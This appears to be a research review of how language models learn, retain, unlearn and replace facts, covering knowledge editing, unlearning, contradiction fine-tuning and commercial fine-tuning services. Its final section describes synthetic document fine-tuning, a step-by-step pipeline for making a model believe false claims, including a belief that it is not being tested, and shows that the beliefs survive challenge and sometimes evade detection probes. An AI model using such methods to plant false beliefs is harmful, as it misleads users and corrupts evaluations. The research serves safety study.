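Knowledge editing comes closer to the case of France and Lyon, because it puts a new answer in place of the old one. Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, tested whether popular facts are harder to edit. They could not count facts in the training text of their main model, Llama-2, so they used three substitutes:

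- how many times people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page in a month;
- how many links the subject has in Wikidata, a database of facts;
- how many two-step paths in Wikidata connect the subject to the answer.

They sorted the CounterFact facts by each measure and edited them with ROME and MEMIT. On the wording used for the edit, success stayed high and declined only gently as popularity rose. On rewordings it declined much more. Compared with the average, the drop was:

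| Measure of popularity | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Page views of the subject | 14 points | 11 points |
| Links of the subject | 21 points | 13 points |
| Paths between subject and answer | 9 points | 7 points |

The measure nearest to the specific fact had the smallest effect. A model's general knowledge of France may therefore matter more than how often it has read that Paris is the capital.

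Much of this pattern could also come from facts the model never learned. When asked directly, the unedited Llama-2 gave the original answer for only 32% of CounterFact facts, and for 57% when the prompt included worked examples. For about one in six facts, it assigned the original answer no higher probability than the false one. Since the model is somewhat more likely to have learned popular facts, sorting by popularity partly separates updates that contradict a learned fact from updates that add a new one. Showing that popularity has an effect among established facts alone would require a separate test.

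Ma and colleagues also measured how often an edited model went back to its old answer. They took 50 facts that MEMIT had successfully changed in Llama-2-7B-chat and had GPT-4, playing an ordinary user, chat with the edited model about related topics for up to five turns. They told GPT-4 not to mention either answer. In 38% of the conversations the model returned to the original answer, and in another 22% it rejected the new answer without returning to the old one. One model edited to name Richard Dawkins as the author of *Misery* stopped giving that answer once the conversation reached his work as a biologist.

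Single prompts produced similar results. After a simple rewording, the old answer reappeared in about 2% of responses with either method. When the prompt disputed the edited answer, the old answer reappeared in 41% of responses with ROME and 34% with MEMIT. One of the two disputing prompts named the old answer, and some of these responses may only repeat it, so the conversations are better evidence that the old answer was still available.

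Ma and colleagues did not break these reversion rates down by popularity, so the rates show that edits are easily undone but not whether edits to popular facts are undone more often.

### Old knowledge and recent knowledge

Researchers who study unlearning often teach a model invented facts and then try to remove them. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this resembles removing knowledge learned in pretraining, using two models that take both images and text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They matched real faces with invented identities and real landmarks with fictitious ones, then fine-tuned the models on the invented material.

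With the unlearning method NPO, knowledge from fine-tuning collapsed within the first pass through the data, while knowledge from pretraining declined much more slowly. Pretraining knowledge also declined more slowly on average across eight methods, but the gap was smaller, partly because some methods removed little knowledge and others badly damaged the model.

Frequency might explain this, since real landmarks presumably appeared in far more of the training text than the invented ones did. But Chew and colleagues did not measure frequency, and the two kinds of knowledge differ in other ways. The models had learned the invented facts more recently, and those facts had fewer connections to anything else. Both the learning and the unlearning of the invented facts used LoRA, so a similar small change to the weights could remove them.

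Chew and colleagues favour the explanation about connections and support it with a proof. If a model learned something by fine-tuning, restoring the earlier weights removes it at no cost to the knowledge the model had before. For knowledge from pretraining there is no earlier version to go back to. They show that the loss of other knowledge is then at least

μγ² / (2K²) − ε₀γ / K

Here γ is how far the score on the unwanted knowledge must fall, and K is the most that score can change per unit of change in the weights. The term μ sets how steeply other knowledge degrades as the weights move, and ε₀ is the most it could initially improve. The bound is positive only because the proof assumes that μ is large enough, which amounts to assuming that the knowledge is entangled. The researchers call this a strong assumption. The formula does not include how often the text stated a fact.

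### Whether models count documents

The simplest account of these results is that a model weighs a claim by the number of documents that make it. For documents mixed together in one round of training, this follows from the loss. Suppose N documents complete a sentence with "Paris" and n complete it with "Lyon". The average loss is lowest when

P(Lyon) = n / (N + n)

With 18.4 million documents for Paris and 5,000 for Lyon, the model should give Lyon a probability of about 0.03%.

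Small models come close to this when researchers control the whole training text. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) describes models of about 10 million parameters trained on text transcripts of nine million puzzle games. In these games a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the rules have changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the player whose games made up the training text switched to the hammer 57% of the time, and the trained models did so 56% of the time. The earlier experiment with two conflicting biographies per person also fits, since the models followed each biography about half the time.

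In real text, the number of times a fact is repeated is only a rough guide to how strongly a model learns it. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, found that models often choose a word that frequently appears near the subject instead of the correct answer. Repetition therefore partly strengthens associations between words, regardless of what the sentences claim. Models can also learn more from some documents than from others. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024), Krasheninnikov and colleagues marked some fine-tuning documents with a random string that signalled useful information. In later training, the models made more use of new documents that carried the string. So a model could in principle learn less from a thousand forum posts than from a few pages that resemble an encyclopaedia.

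Document counts fail most clearly as a predictor of the model's answer when one group of documents comes after the other. A few thousand documents in a later round of training can make a model assert a claim that its pretraining text contradicted far more often. One reason is that the formula above describes training on both groups together, while fine-tuning here uses only the Lyon documents. The fine-tuning loss is lowest when Lyon has a probability of 1, however many times the model read "Paris" in pretraining. The later documents are also concentrated, so they push the model in the same direction at almost every step, and their effect has had little time to fade.

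Another reason is that most of the 18 million mentions of Paris taught the model almost nothing, because it already expected them. The toy model from the previous section can show how large this effect might be. Let S be the log-odds of Paris against Lyon. If the two start out even and the model trains only on Paris, the amount of training needed to reach S is

t = ½ (S + eˢ − 1)

Confidence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the training, and ten times as much adds about 2.3 to S. Training on Lyon until the two are even again takes

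t = ½ (S + 1 − e⁻ˢ)

which is roughly half of S. Suppose pretraining has left the odds at 1,749,344 to 1, the median count for the high group of capitals. Then S is 14.4. Building it up took about 875,000 units of training and undoing it takes 7.7.

This holds only for the wording used in training. The next table also shows how much training it takes to change the answer to an untrained wording, again with an overlap of 0.5 between wordings. It compares odds equal to the two median counts for capitals.

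| Odds for the old answer | Trained wording | Untrained wording, after training on one | Untrained wording, after training on ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,897 to 1 | 4.7 | 2,457 | 10.6 |
| 1,749,344 to 1 | 7.7 | 874,686 | 18.2 |

The frequent fact appears 357 times as often in the training text as the rare one. Replacing it takes 1.6 times as much training when the model is tested on the wording it was trained on. When the model is tested on other wordings, replacing the frequent fact takes 1.7 times as much training if the model trains on ten wordings, but 356 times as much if it trains on only one. This suggests that repetition protects a fact well against an update in a single phrasing but only slightly against a varied one.

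That resembles the editing results, where edits to popular facts failed mainly on reworded prompts. But AdamW would again shrink the contrast, and if the log-odds rose at a constant rate, the ratio would be 1.7 in all three columns.

### What else sets frequent facts apart

Capitals and famous authors differ from obscure facts in more than their counts, and any of the differences might account for their resistance.

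Frequency probably makes a fact harder to replace by raising the model's confidence in it. A model usually gives a frequent fact a higher probability, which leaves less for any new answer. But a model can be more confident in one of two facts that appear equally often. If frequency matters only through confidence, a developer could measure the probability the model gives the new answer before fine-tuning and ignore the counts, which people outside the company can't obtain for most models.

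A stronger alternative explanation is that frequent facts are harder to remove because they are linked to more other facts. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers and then removed sets of pictures whose internal representations overlapped to different degrees with those of the remaining pictures. Every unlearning method performed worse when this overlap, or entanglement, was greater. Well-known subjects have more links to other facts, so frequency and entanglement tend to rise together in real text. They did not rise together in the invented biographies, yet frequent facts still left more traces after unlearning. Frequency therefore seems to have some effect of its own, though the biography experiment can't show whether it matters more or less than entanglement in a real model.

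Zhao and colleagues also found that "memorised" examples are harder to remove, but this does not support the frequency hypothesis because of how they define the word. They call an example memorised if the model gets it right only when that example was in the training data. These tend to be oddities such as mislabelled pictures. A sentence about Paris is hardly memorised in this sense, since a model trained without it would answer just as well. Removing the fact about Paris takes a great deal of work, even though removing any one document about it takes none.

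"Harder" can also mean that removal takes more training or that it does more damage to the model's other abilities, and data that is harder to remove in one sense may be easier in the other. In *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) removed sentence pairs from a small translation model. Unusual pairs took more steps to remove but did little harm to the model's translations. With typical pairs, translation quality fell quickly as unlearning continued. The study compared typical and unusual pairs rather than frequent and rare ones, but its results show why studies should report both the amount of training used and the damage done.

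The kind of fact also matters. Krishnan and colleagues compared capitals with capitals and books with books, whereas Ma and colleagues mixed many relations, some of which behaved oddly. For example, FIFA was the answer for every fact in their data about which organisation someone or something belongs to.

Finally, text about frequent facts is often unanimous. Almost no pretraining text names a capital of France other than Paris. The puzzle-game study by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues is one of the few to vary repetition and unanimity separately. They controlled how many games featured a rule (900, 9,000 or 90,000) and how often the rule turned out to have changed. Models switched tools more readily for rules that changed more often. Contrary to the usual expectation, models did not resist evidence more when they had seen a rule often. They responded less to each failure when they had seen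 the rule in only 900 games.

The model read the evidence, a failed attempt earlier in the same game, in its prompt. Its weights did not change, so this is closer to a conflict between memory and prompt than to retraining. Frequent rules also came with frequent examples of what to do when they failed, which a fact like the capital of France does not have. In a first look at a much larger model, OLMo-3-7B, the researchers found the more familiar pattern, in which the model switched less after one failure when its prior was stronger.

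They then changed the weights using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Whether the model learned the alternative depended on how often it had appeared in the training games. When the switch to the hammer had appeared in 1 of 23 relevant decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts learned it. When it had appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it, and reinforcement learning made the switch even rarer. With four to eight times as much training at the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs succeeded. Reinforcement learning can only reward actions the model tries, whereas fine-tuning supplies the new answer, so a low prior probability should be much less of an obstacle to fine-tuning.

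### From removing a fact to replacing it

The most direct evidence on frequency concerns unlearning, but frequency should have a smaller effect on replacement. Gradient ascent changes the old answer's score at a rate of 1 − p, where p is that answer's probability, so the rate is close to zero when the model is almost sure of the answer. In the toy model, unlearning exactly retraces the path of learning, so bringing Paris and Lyon back to even odds takes ½ (S + eˢ − 1), or about 875,000 units for the high group of capitals and 2,450 for the low group. Replacement trains the model on the new answer, whose probability is tiny at first, so the updates are at full strength from the start. It takes 7.7 units for the high group and 4.7 for the low group.

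The difference in real unlearning runs is far smaller than 357-fold. Question accuracy fell about equally for frequent and rare biographies, and the gap appeared only in the completions, which the unlearning had not trained on. But the argument is still right about the direction of the effect, and it suggests that results from gradient ascent overstate how much repetition would protect a fact against a conflicting update.

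Of the three methods Krishnan and colleagues tried, refusal training is the most like replacement, because it teaches a definite new answer with the ordinary loss. It is also the one that showed no effect of frequency on the biographies. The models had learned a new reply to a question but kept the old fact everywhere else, both for people they had read about often and for those they had read about less. Since neither group had lost anything on the biographies, no difference between them could appear.

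## Learning about an unknown entity compared with changing a known fact

Repetition protects an answer the model already has, and a model has no stored answer about an invented person. Learning a fact about that person should therefore be easier than changing a fact about France. Tests of this prediction have had mixed results. In one experiment, models learned contradictory facts more slowly than new ones and forgot far more in the process. In another, a model adopted false answers more often for facts it knew than for facts it didn't. Most of these comparisons also varied something besides whether the model had an old answer.

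### Adding and contradicting facts in the same model

Clemente and colleagues made the most direct comparison, mostly with GPT-2 small. In one version of the experiment, they trained the model on 2,000 facts, which stood in for its existing knowledge, and then on 1,000 new facts. In the other, the model learned both sets of facts, and the researchers then trained it on 1,000 statements that contradicted the second set. For example, a model that had learned that someone's mother tongue was French might then be trained on a statement that it was English. None of the contradictions concerned the original 2,000 facts, so any loss of those facts was a side effect of the training.

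After ordinary fine-tuning on the new facts, the model still answered about 93% of the old ones correctly. Contradictions did much more harm, even in small numbers:

| Contradictions trained | Accuracy on unrelated old facts | New answer given, trained wording | New answer given, other wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 57.6% |
| 100 | 23.8% | 99.8% | 43.4% |
| 1,000 | 18.2% | 99.1% | 44.2% |

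The researchers write that accuracy on unrelated facts dropped below 60%, which understates the loss under ordinary fine-tuning. They also write that fewer contradictions do less damage, but the runs with ten contradictions lost the most. Results for those runs varied considerably between repetitions, and the study has no matching run with ten additions. Training a small model on any ten sentences until it has learned them might harm it, whether or not they contradict anything. The comparison at 1,000 is better controlled, and the figures there are 93% and 18%.

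Contradictions took twice as many passes to learn, so the extra training could explain part of that gap. The LoRA runs suggest it doesn't explain all of it, because they used the same fixed settings for both kinds of update and only the contradictions caused heavy losses.

They also tried to protect the old facts by updating only some of the network's neurons, meaning here the individual units in its attention and feed-forward layers. They recorded how strongly earlier training had pushed on each neuron and compared several choices:

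- plastic neurons, which earlier training had pushed on least;
- stubborn neurons, which it had pushed on most;
- candidate neurons, which the new data would push on most;
- specific neurons, which are candidates that are not also stubborn.

When the researchers added new facts by updating only plastic neurons, accuracy on the old facts stayed above 98%, although the model needed more neurons to learn the new facts. When they trained the model on 1,000 contradictions using 8,000 neurons, accuracy on the old facts fell to between 16% and 24% whichever neurons they chose, including a random selection. With plastic neurons, the model learned only 28% of the contradictions, yet its accuracy on the old facts still fell to 22%. GPT-2 XL, a larger model, also lost old facts in runs where it failed to learn the contradictions.

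The damage can therefore occur even if the new answer doesn't replace the old one. One possible reason is that a statement contradicting a confident answer starts with a very high loss and keeps producing large gradients until the model learns it. If training can change only unsuitable neurons, it may change them a lot without the model learning the new answer.

### Recently learned facts as a substitute for old ones

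The contradicted facts came from earlier fine-tuning in the same experiment, not from pretraining. The results therefore show what happens when one fine-tuning update contradicts another, but not how much harder it is to contradict a fact that appeared thousands of times in pretraining. GPT-2 small would have been a poor subject for that test, because in a different experiment that required facts the model had already learned, the researchers could extract only 600.

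Fine-tuning had just made the model very accurate on the facts in this comparison, and it isn't clear how that affects the result. Chew and colleagues found that knowledge from fine-tuning was easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, so facts learned in pretraining might resist contradiction more strongly. But the model may have been more confident about these facts than a small model is about most of what it learned in pretraining, which could have made them harder to overwrite.

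The damage figures may also overstate the harm to facts learned in pretraining. The model had learned the 2,000 old facts only recently, from short, simple statements, and facts that appear in pretraining text in many different wordings might survive better. Adding facts did even less visible harm to GPT-2 XL, a larger model, but the researchers warn that 2,000 facts are a small share of the facts it has stored, so they could have missed losses elsewhere.

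The study's classifier for familiar, novel and conflicting statements did use facts from pretraining. The researchers later found that it could work without the model's internal activity, reaching 85% accuracy with just four probabilities, which covered the last three tokens of a statement and the statement as a whole. A fuller description of the output probabilities raised accuracy to 98%. So even before any further training, a model's outputs usually differ between a statement that contradicts its answer and one about something absent from its training data. The two kinds of update start from different probabilities, but the classifier can't show which takes more training.

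### Commercial fine-tuning services in 2024

Many developers can fine-tune a model only through its owner's paid service. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested such services from OpenAI and Google on five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models are now about two years old, and the companies disclosed little about how the services trained them, so the scores describe those services as they were then.

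The researchers trained each model on pairs of questions and answers, then tested it with modified questions. On average, the models answered 37% correctly when the knowledge was new and 19% when it updated something they already knew. This looks like evidence that existing knowledge is about twice as hard to change, but the modified questions did not ask for the same thing. The table gives averages for the three OpenAI models:

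| Training material | Modified question | Score on trained questions | Score on modified questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New: news from September 2024 | The same question reworded | 100% | 73% |
| New: invented people | The same question reworded | 97% | 48% |
| Update: renamed functions in a code library | Write code that uses the new name | 98% | 10% |
| Update: changed medical guidelines | Apply the guideline to a patient | 76% | 40% |

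The table leaves out the two Gemini models, which learned almost nothing in three of the four sets, even on the questions they had trained on. They lower both overall averages but provide no evidence about conflict.

The 37% for new knowledge measures whether a model can recall an answer when the question is reworded, while the 19% for updates measures whether it can use the answer in a different task. The benchmark also tests whether models can use new facts. For example, after learning that an invented person weighs 189 pounds, a model had to answer whether that person weighs more than 150 pounds. The OpenAI models averaged 53% on such questions both before and after fine-tuning. On questions comparing two invented people, they went from 35% to 33%. Fine-tuning on new facts therefore helped little when the models had to do more than repeat them.

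That doesn't show that the two kinds of update are equally hard, because a yes-or-no question about weight is very different from a medical case. The medical cases also have no score from before fine-tuning. The Gemini models answered 16% and 22% of them correctly despite learning little elsewhere, so some of the OpenAI models' 40% probably came from what those models already knew.

Scores on the trained questions are easier to compare. For the code updates, Wu, Wu and Zou kept only function names that the model had answered correctly beforehand, so the new names conflicted with what it knew. The OpenAI models learned 98% of the new names, about the same as for news and invented people. The researchers also trained on updates for at most 20 passes instead of 30, because performance levelled off sooner. These results show no sign of the slower learning seen in GPT-2.

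The medical set is less clearly a test of conflict. The researchers removed questions to which the model already gave the new answer but didn't check that it gave the old one, so in some cases it may have had no firm answer.

When a language model fails to apply an updated fact, it may return to the old answer or give one that is neither old nor new. GPT-4o made both kinds of error. It learned that the age for routine vaccination against RSV, a respiratory virus, had risen from 60 to 75, and it answered the trained question correctly. But when the researchers described a healthy 72-year-old patient, it reverted to the old threshold and recommended the vaccine on the grounds that the guideline covered people aged 60 and over. GPT-4o also learned that a function called chi2 had been renamed chi_squared, but when it had to write code, it used chi2_stat, which was neither name.

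Training on new facts failed in much the same way. GPT-4o learned that the temperature at the start of a baseball game was 103 degrees, then answered 93 when the researchers reworded the question. A low score on updates may therefore come partly from weak learning of the new answer rather than resistance from the old one.

The researchers suggest that the medical updates were easier because a model often already assigns reasonable probability to several treatments, so training only has to shift probability among them. The code updates required a name the model had never learned. This explanation depends on how probable the new answer was before the update rather than on how confident the model was in the old one.

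### The difficulty of adding unknown facts

Adding a new fact can be difficult too. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that a model learned unknown facts slowly, and that its wrong answers about previously known facts increased roughly linearly as it learned more unknown facts. The study compared unknown facts with known ones and included no deliberate contradictions, so it shows that adding a fact is harder than confirming one, but not whether contradicting a fact is harder still.

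Experiments by Zucchet and colleagues with invented biographies suggest why it is hard to teach a model about new people after training. As the models learned facts about the people in the training text, they also began to make confident wrong predictions about people they had never seen. Fine-tuning on a new person therefore often had to replace a wrong prediction, so an update about an unknown entity can resemble a mild conflict. Fine-tuning on new people also quickly corrupted what the models had stored about the original ones.

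This seems hard to reconcile with the 93% of old facts that GPT-2 small kept after additions. The experiments differ in the models, the number of facts and how each model first learned them, so the share that survives additions probably varies widely.

More evidence on this comes from Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B facts about invented subjects, using five relations such as author and capital. They then tested its knowledge of real facts from ten other relations, such as native language and record label. The results depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step:

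| Model | New facts, multiple choice | Unrelated real facts, multiple choice | Unrelated real facts, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | not applicable | 71% | 17% |
| Very low learning rate | 5% | 70% | 31% |
| Higher learning rate | 91% | 55% | 26% |

The researchers conclude that the training preserved unrelated knowledge. The rise in free-answer accuracy supports this, but multiple-choice scores fell by 16 percentage points at the rate where the model learned most of the new facts. Free answers can improve without any gain in knowledge, because training teaches the model to reply with a short name. This may explain why they improved most at the lowest rate, where the model learned almost none of the new facts. The multiple-choice loss is harder to explain this way and probably reflects real damage to the model's unrelated knowledge.

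The same study also found that varied wording helps a model learn facts about an unknown subject. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 100 invented facts for each relation and tested it with questions worded differently from those in training. When the model saw each fact ten times in a single wording, it answered 52% of these questions correctly. When it saw each fact once in each of ten wordings, it answered 91% correctly.

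Each fact appeared the same number of times in both conditions, although the varied wordings contained about twice as many tokens in total. Extra training on the single wording would probably not have closed the gap, because accuracy was no higher after ten passes than after six. A model can therefore fail to generalise a new fact even when it conflicts with no established fact. The toy model predicts that extra wordings help even more when the new fact contradicts an established one. Testing that would require running the same comparison on facts the language model has already learned.

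### Absurd facts that models remember

Conflict with known facts can also make a statement more memorable. For *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), Sun, Miller and colleagues wrote five short passages of absurd claims. One stated that clouds are sheep grazing in the sky, and another that mammals came to Earth from Uranus 79 million years ago. The researchers inserted reworded versions of a passage while fine-tuning PaLM-8B, a Google model, on ordinary instructions. They then continued the ordinary training without it and measured how well the model still predicted the passage's unusual keywords.

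Each absurd passage also had a mundane and a jumbled version with the same keywords, for comparison. The mundane version of the cloud passage puts the sheep on a farm, along with gnomes and a tomato. The jumbled version has the same opening as the absurd one but scrambles the words that follow.

The model still predicted many of the keywords from the absurd passages 10,000 training steps after the last insertion. It forgot the mundane and jumbled versions much sooner. Even ten insertions of an absurd passage had a lasting effect, and one insertion every 1,200 steps was enough for the model to predict the keywords perfectly. Sun and colleagues conclude that models best retain statements that fall between full consistency with what they know and complete randomness.

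Surprise alone can't explain this, because the jumbled text was presumably also very hard to predict. The model may retain a coherent passage about clouds longer because it already has a detailed representation of clouds that it can link the new words to. Jumbled text offers few such stable links.

The memory may also have lasted partly because the weight changes from the absurd passages were almost perpendicular to those from the ordinary training, so later training on ordinary instructions would have done little to undo them. The cosine similarity between the two sets of changes was 0.003, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

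These results seem to contradict the GPT-2 experiments, in which contradictions were harder to learn, but the two studies measured different things. Sun and colleagues tested whether the model could complete the passage, not how it would answer if asked what clouds are. A model might complete "clouds are actually" with a word about sheep and still explain rain correctly. The passages also often address questions for which a model has no specific answer to replace, such as what starfish trade on the ocean floor.

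The comparison also doesn't include unknown entities, because the mundane versions describe ordinary scenes with no invented person or place for the model to learn about. The three versions share keywords but differ in subject, grammar and coherence, and there were only five sets. The study is good evidence that models retain striking false text for a long time, but it can't show whether replacing a known fact is easier than adding an unknown one.

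A preliminary test, which inserted false statements from CounterFact with one-word answers, was closer to a real conflict. After 100 insertions, the model retained these answers for thousands of steps without further insertions. Conflict with pretraining did not prevent the model from learning them, but the test included no novel facts for comparison.

The absurd passages affected other answers too. After training on the claim that mammals arrived 79 million years ago, the model used 79 when completing statements about how fast mammals run, how far they travel and how much DNA they have. The mundane and jumbled versions caused much less of this. Training on contradictions also affected unrelated facts in GPT-2, but it made the model forget those facts rather than insert details from the new text.

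### Giving false answers to known and unknown facts

Wu, Das and colleagues also compared known and unknown facts, using real subjects for both. They chose 2,000 facts from five relations and replaced each answer with a false one, such as Paris for the capital of Germany. They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the false versions in two stages. The model first memorised each subject and its false answer, joined by a meaningless marker. It then trained on ordinary questions about the same kinds of fact, which taught it what the marker stood for.

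Before this training, the model could answer 30% of the original facts correctly across the test questions. The researchers treated these as known and the rest as unknown. Afterwards they checked which answers the model gave:

| Answer after training | Known facts | Unknown facts |
|---|---|---|
| False answer, with or without the original | 66.3% | 55.6% |
| Original answer only | 12.2% | 7.1% |
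| Neither | 21.4% | 37.2% |

The false answer appeared more often for known facts, the opposite of what we would expect if existing knowledge blocked new answers. However, for more than half of the 66.3% of known facts where the false answer appeared, the model also gave the original answer. It gave the false answer alone for only 29.1% of known facts, and the original answer still appeared, alone or with the false one, for 49.4%. So the model often learned the new answer for a known fact without replacing the old one.

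The groups contained different facts, which could explain why the false answer appeared more often for the known ones. Known facts tend to concern better-known subjects, and a model may learn any new answer more easily for a name it has often seen. The false answers may also have had different prior probabilities. A model trained on a lot of text about Germany already associates it with other European capitals, so Paris may be fairly easy to teach as a false answer. For an obscure place, the false answer might be a name the model rarely associates with anything.

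The labels are imperfect as well. The model gave the original answer for 7.1% of the facts labeled unknown after training on false versions of them. It can't have learned those answers from the new text. It probably knew some of them beforehand but didn't reliably produce them, and it may have guessed others.

The test also used a single small model and an unusual training method. Still, it shows why counting new answers is not enough to compare the two kinds of update. To succeed, the model may need only to give the new answer for an unknown fact, but for a known fact it must also stop giving the old one.

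### What would count as a matched comparison

In a matched comparison, the groups of facts would differ only in whether the model already had an answer. This is difficult with real facts because researchers can't randomly choose which ones a model has learned, but they can with facts about invented people. A researcher could write two answers for each person, such as two employers, and randomly choose half of the people for a first round of training. That round would teach the model the first employer of each chosen person, in many wordings, until it answered reliably. A second round would then teach it the second employer for everyone, using the same number of examples and wordings for each person.

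The half of the people left out of the first round would be new to the model, while it would already have learned an answer for each of the others. The researcher could then attribute differences in learning speed, answers to reworded questions and damage to other facts to the earlier answer. Varying the length of the first round and the time between rounds would also test how much the repetition and age of that answer matter. Pham and colleagues have already created invented biographies with two answers each, but they trained on both versions together.

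The GPT-2 experiments come closest to this design. They used the same model and similar statements for both kinds of update, and support the claim that contradicting a recently learned fact takes longer and does more damage than adding a new one. They don't show whether this holds for facts learned in pretraining or for current models, which are far larger than GPT-2.

The evidence on established facts is weaker because the tests compared different kinds of tasks or different facts. In the tests of commercial services, the 37% came from rewording and the 19% from writing code and treating patients. On the trained questions, where the tasks were more alike, the OpenAI models learned new function names about as completely as new facts. The test on Qwen used the same training and questions for both groups but different facts, and the new answer appeared more often when the model knew the old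 one. Neither result supports the idea that established facts prevent a model from learning a new answer. In both, the difficulty appeared later, when the model had to use the new answer in another task or give it without the old one.

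## How far training on many documents can make a model believe a false fact

In many of those experiments, the models were trained on the new answer as a short statement or a question with its answer, and they had trouble using it in other contexts. Synthetic document fine-tuning instead trains a model on thousands of full-length texts of many kinds that contain the claim, roughly as pretraining data would if the claim were true. Safety researchers use it to give a model a false belief, for example that nobody is testing it, and then watch how it behaves. They have also used it to replace dangerous knowledge with plausible errors.

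### How the method works

Slocum and colleagues adapted a pipeline that researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, had published earlier in 2025. One of their false claims concerned a real vote. In August 2022, 59% of Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. In the false version the amendment passed by 52% to 48%. These are the steps for turning such a claim into training data:

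1. Describe, in several paragraphs, a world in which the claim holds. The Kansas description credits high turnout in rural counties and adds that a six-week abortion ban took effect at once.
2. Have a language model list types of document that could mention the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers.
3. Have it propose specific documents of each type.
4. Have it write them in full, at about 500 tokens each.
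5. Have it criticise each draft and revise it.
6. Put a short tag at the start of every document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
7. Fine-tune the target model on the mixture with the usual next-token loss.

The first step includes a description so that the documents agree on the false fact's consequences. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, the description can specify whether the Earth's year is still the same length. Sutradhar and Roger used a similar method and varied the texts systematically. Their model generated eighteen document types for each claim and wrote in six registers, from encyclopaedic to casual, and at three lengths. Some documents stated the claim outright, while others took it for granted or mentioned it only in passing. A final edit removed hedging and any allusion to the true fact.

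Without the sixth step, models brought up the claim where it didn't belong. For example, a model trained on a false story about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, might mention Relyvrio to a user who asked about careers in health policy. The training computes no loss on the tag, so the model learns to write about the claim after seeing the tag and is less likely to do so elsewhere.

For their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open instruction-tuned model, on one claim at a time. They used LoRA, with 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages for each claim. The synthetic documents cost around $80 per claim to write and came to about 20 million tokens, which is very little text compared with the millions of passages that support a famous fact such as the capital of France.

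### Results for 24 false claims

The 24 claims came from the four classes introduced earlier, which run from events after the model's training cutoff to egregious falsehoods. The researchers compared document training with two methods that need less computation. The first was prompting. They had Claude write 20 system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) that asserted the claim, and kept the most effective. The second was AlphaEdit, a knowledge-editing method. The researchers used another model to classify whether each answer fitted a world where the claim was true or the real world, and discarded ambiguous answers.

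The table gives the results for document training. The last column shows whether a probe trained to detect implanted falsehoods classified the claim as false.

| Class of claim | Used in related tasks | Kept under challenge | Specialised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the cutoff | Yes, but the original model often favoured the claim too | Mostly | Missed all |
| Recent events before the cutoff | Yes | Mostly | Missed 3 of 5 |
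| Subtle technical falsehoods | Yes | Mostly | Caught |
| Egregious falsehoods | Less reliably | Often not | Caught |

The related tasks never asked about the claim directly. One model had been trained on the claim that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When the researchers asked it to improve a trading algorithm, it included the effect in its plan and cited the invented scientist who had supposedly discovered it. Another model, trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The claims also carried over to Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the training documents were in English.

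AlphaEdit performed poorly throughout. It links a subject to an answer, and a story like the Kansas vote is hard to split into such pairs without losing the context that connects them. Prompting did much better. Prompted models used most claims in related tasks about as readily as models trained on documents did, but often abandoned them when challenged. Using a claim in a new task therefore doesn't show whether a model has absorbed it or is following its instructions.

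*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) found a much larger gap between what models answered and what they did. It compared training on false content with matched training on truthful content in eight models. At a dose of 1,000, presumably counted in documents, the models trained on false content gave the false answer to direct questions at least 95.8% of the time. But in Guess the Capital, a game in which a fixed procedure turns factual answers into a scored choice of card, they made false choices only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the models trained on truthful content.

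These results don't necessarily contradict the ones from Llama. Slocum and colleagues used up to 40 times as many documents, if the dose is a number of documents, and generated them to be as varied as possible. Also, one study measured the share of answers that fitted the false world, while the other measured a change in choices within one game. But the comparison shows that asking a model directly can badly overstate how much training on false documents affects its decisions.

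A second experiment by Tian and Rizoiu suggests that models can keep the gist of a claim but lose its details. They trained models on misleading Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The models generated the claim that police had arrested people for arson even after they stopped reproducing the posts' inflated number of arrests. The misleading wording had this effect even when the researchers kept the number in the training text at 24, so a test that checked only the number would have missed it.

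### How the claims held up under challenge

The model still said the Kansas amendment had passed after the researchers warned it that its fine-tuning contained something false. They then presented its answer as the work of a different model with false beliefs and asked what was wrong with the answer. The model raised a muddled objection about the six-week ban and repeated that the amendment had passed. A model given the false claim only in its prompt corrected the error immediately.

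The model's belief in the false inverse cube law was less robust. Under the real law, doubling the distance between two objects cuts the force to a quarter, while under the false one it falls to an eighth. The trained model applied the false law in physics problems but rejected it when asked for criticism.

The gravity model probably found the error because its pretraining text contained many worked examples, planetary orbits and derivations that depend on the inverse square law, and documents about the false law could contradict only some of them. Far less text depends on the result of one state referendum. Asking for a criticism also hints that the text contains an error, but that is a less likely explanation for the difference, since the Kansas model received the same hint and couldn't find the error.

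Slocum and colleagues also gave models full descriptions of the true and false worlds and asked which was real. This test was harder than a direct question. For egregious claims, neither prompting nor document training got models to favour the false world consistently.

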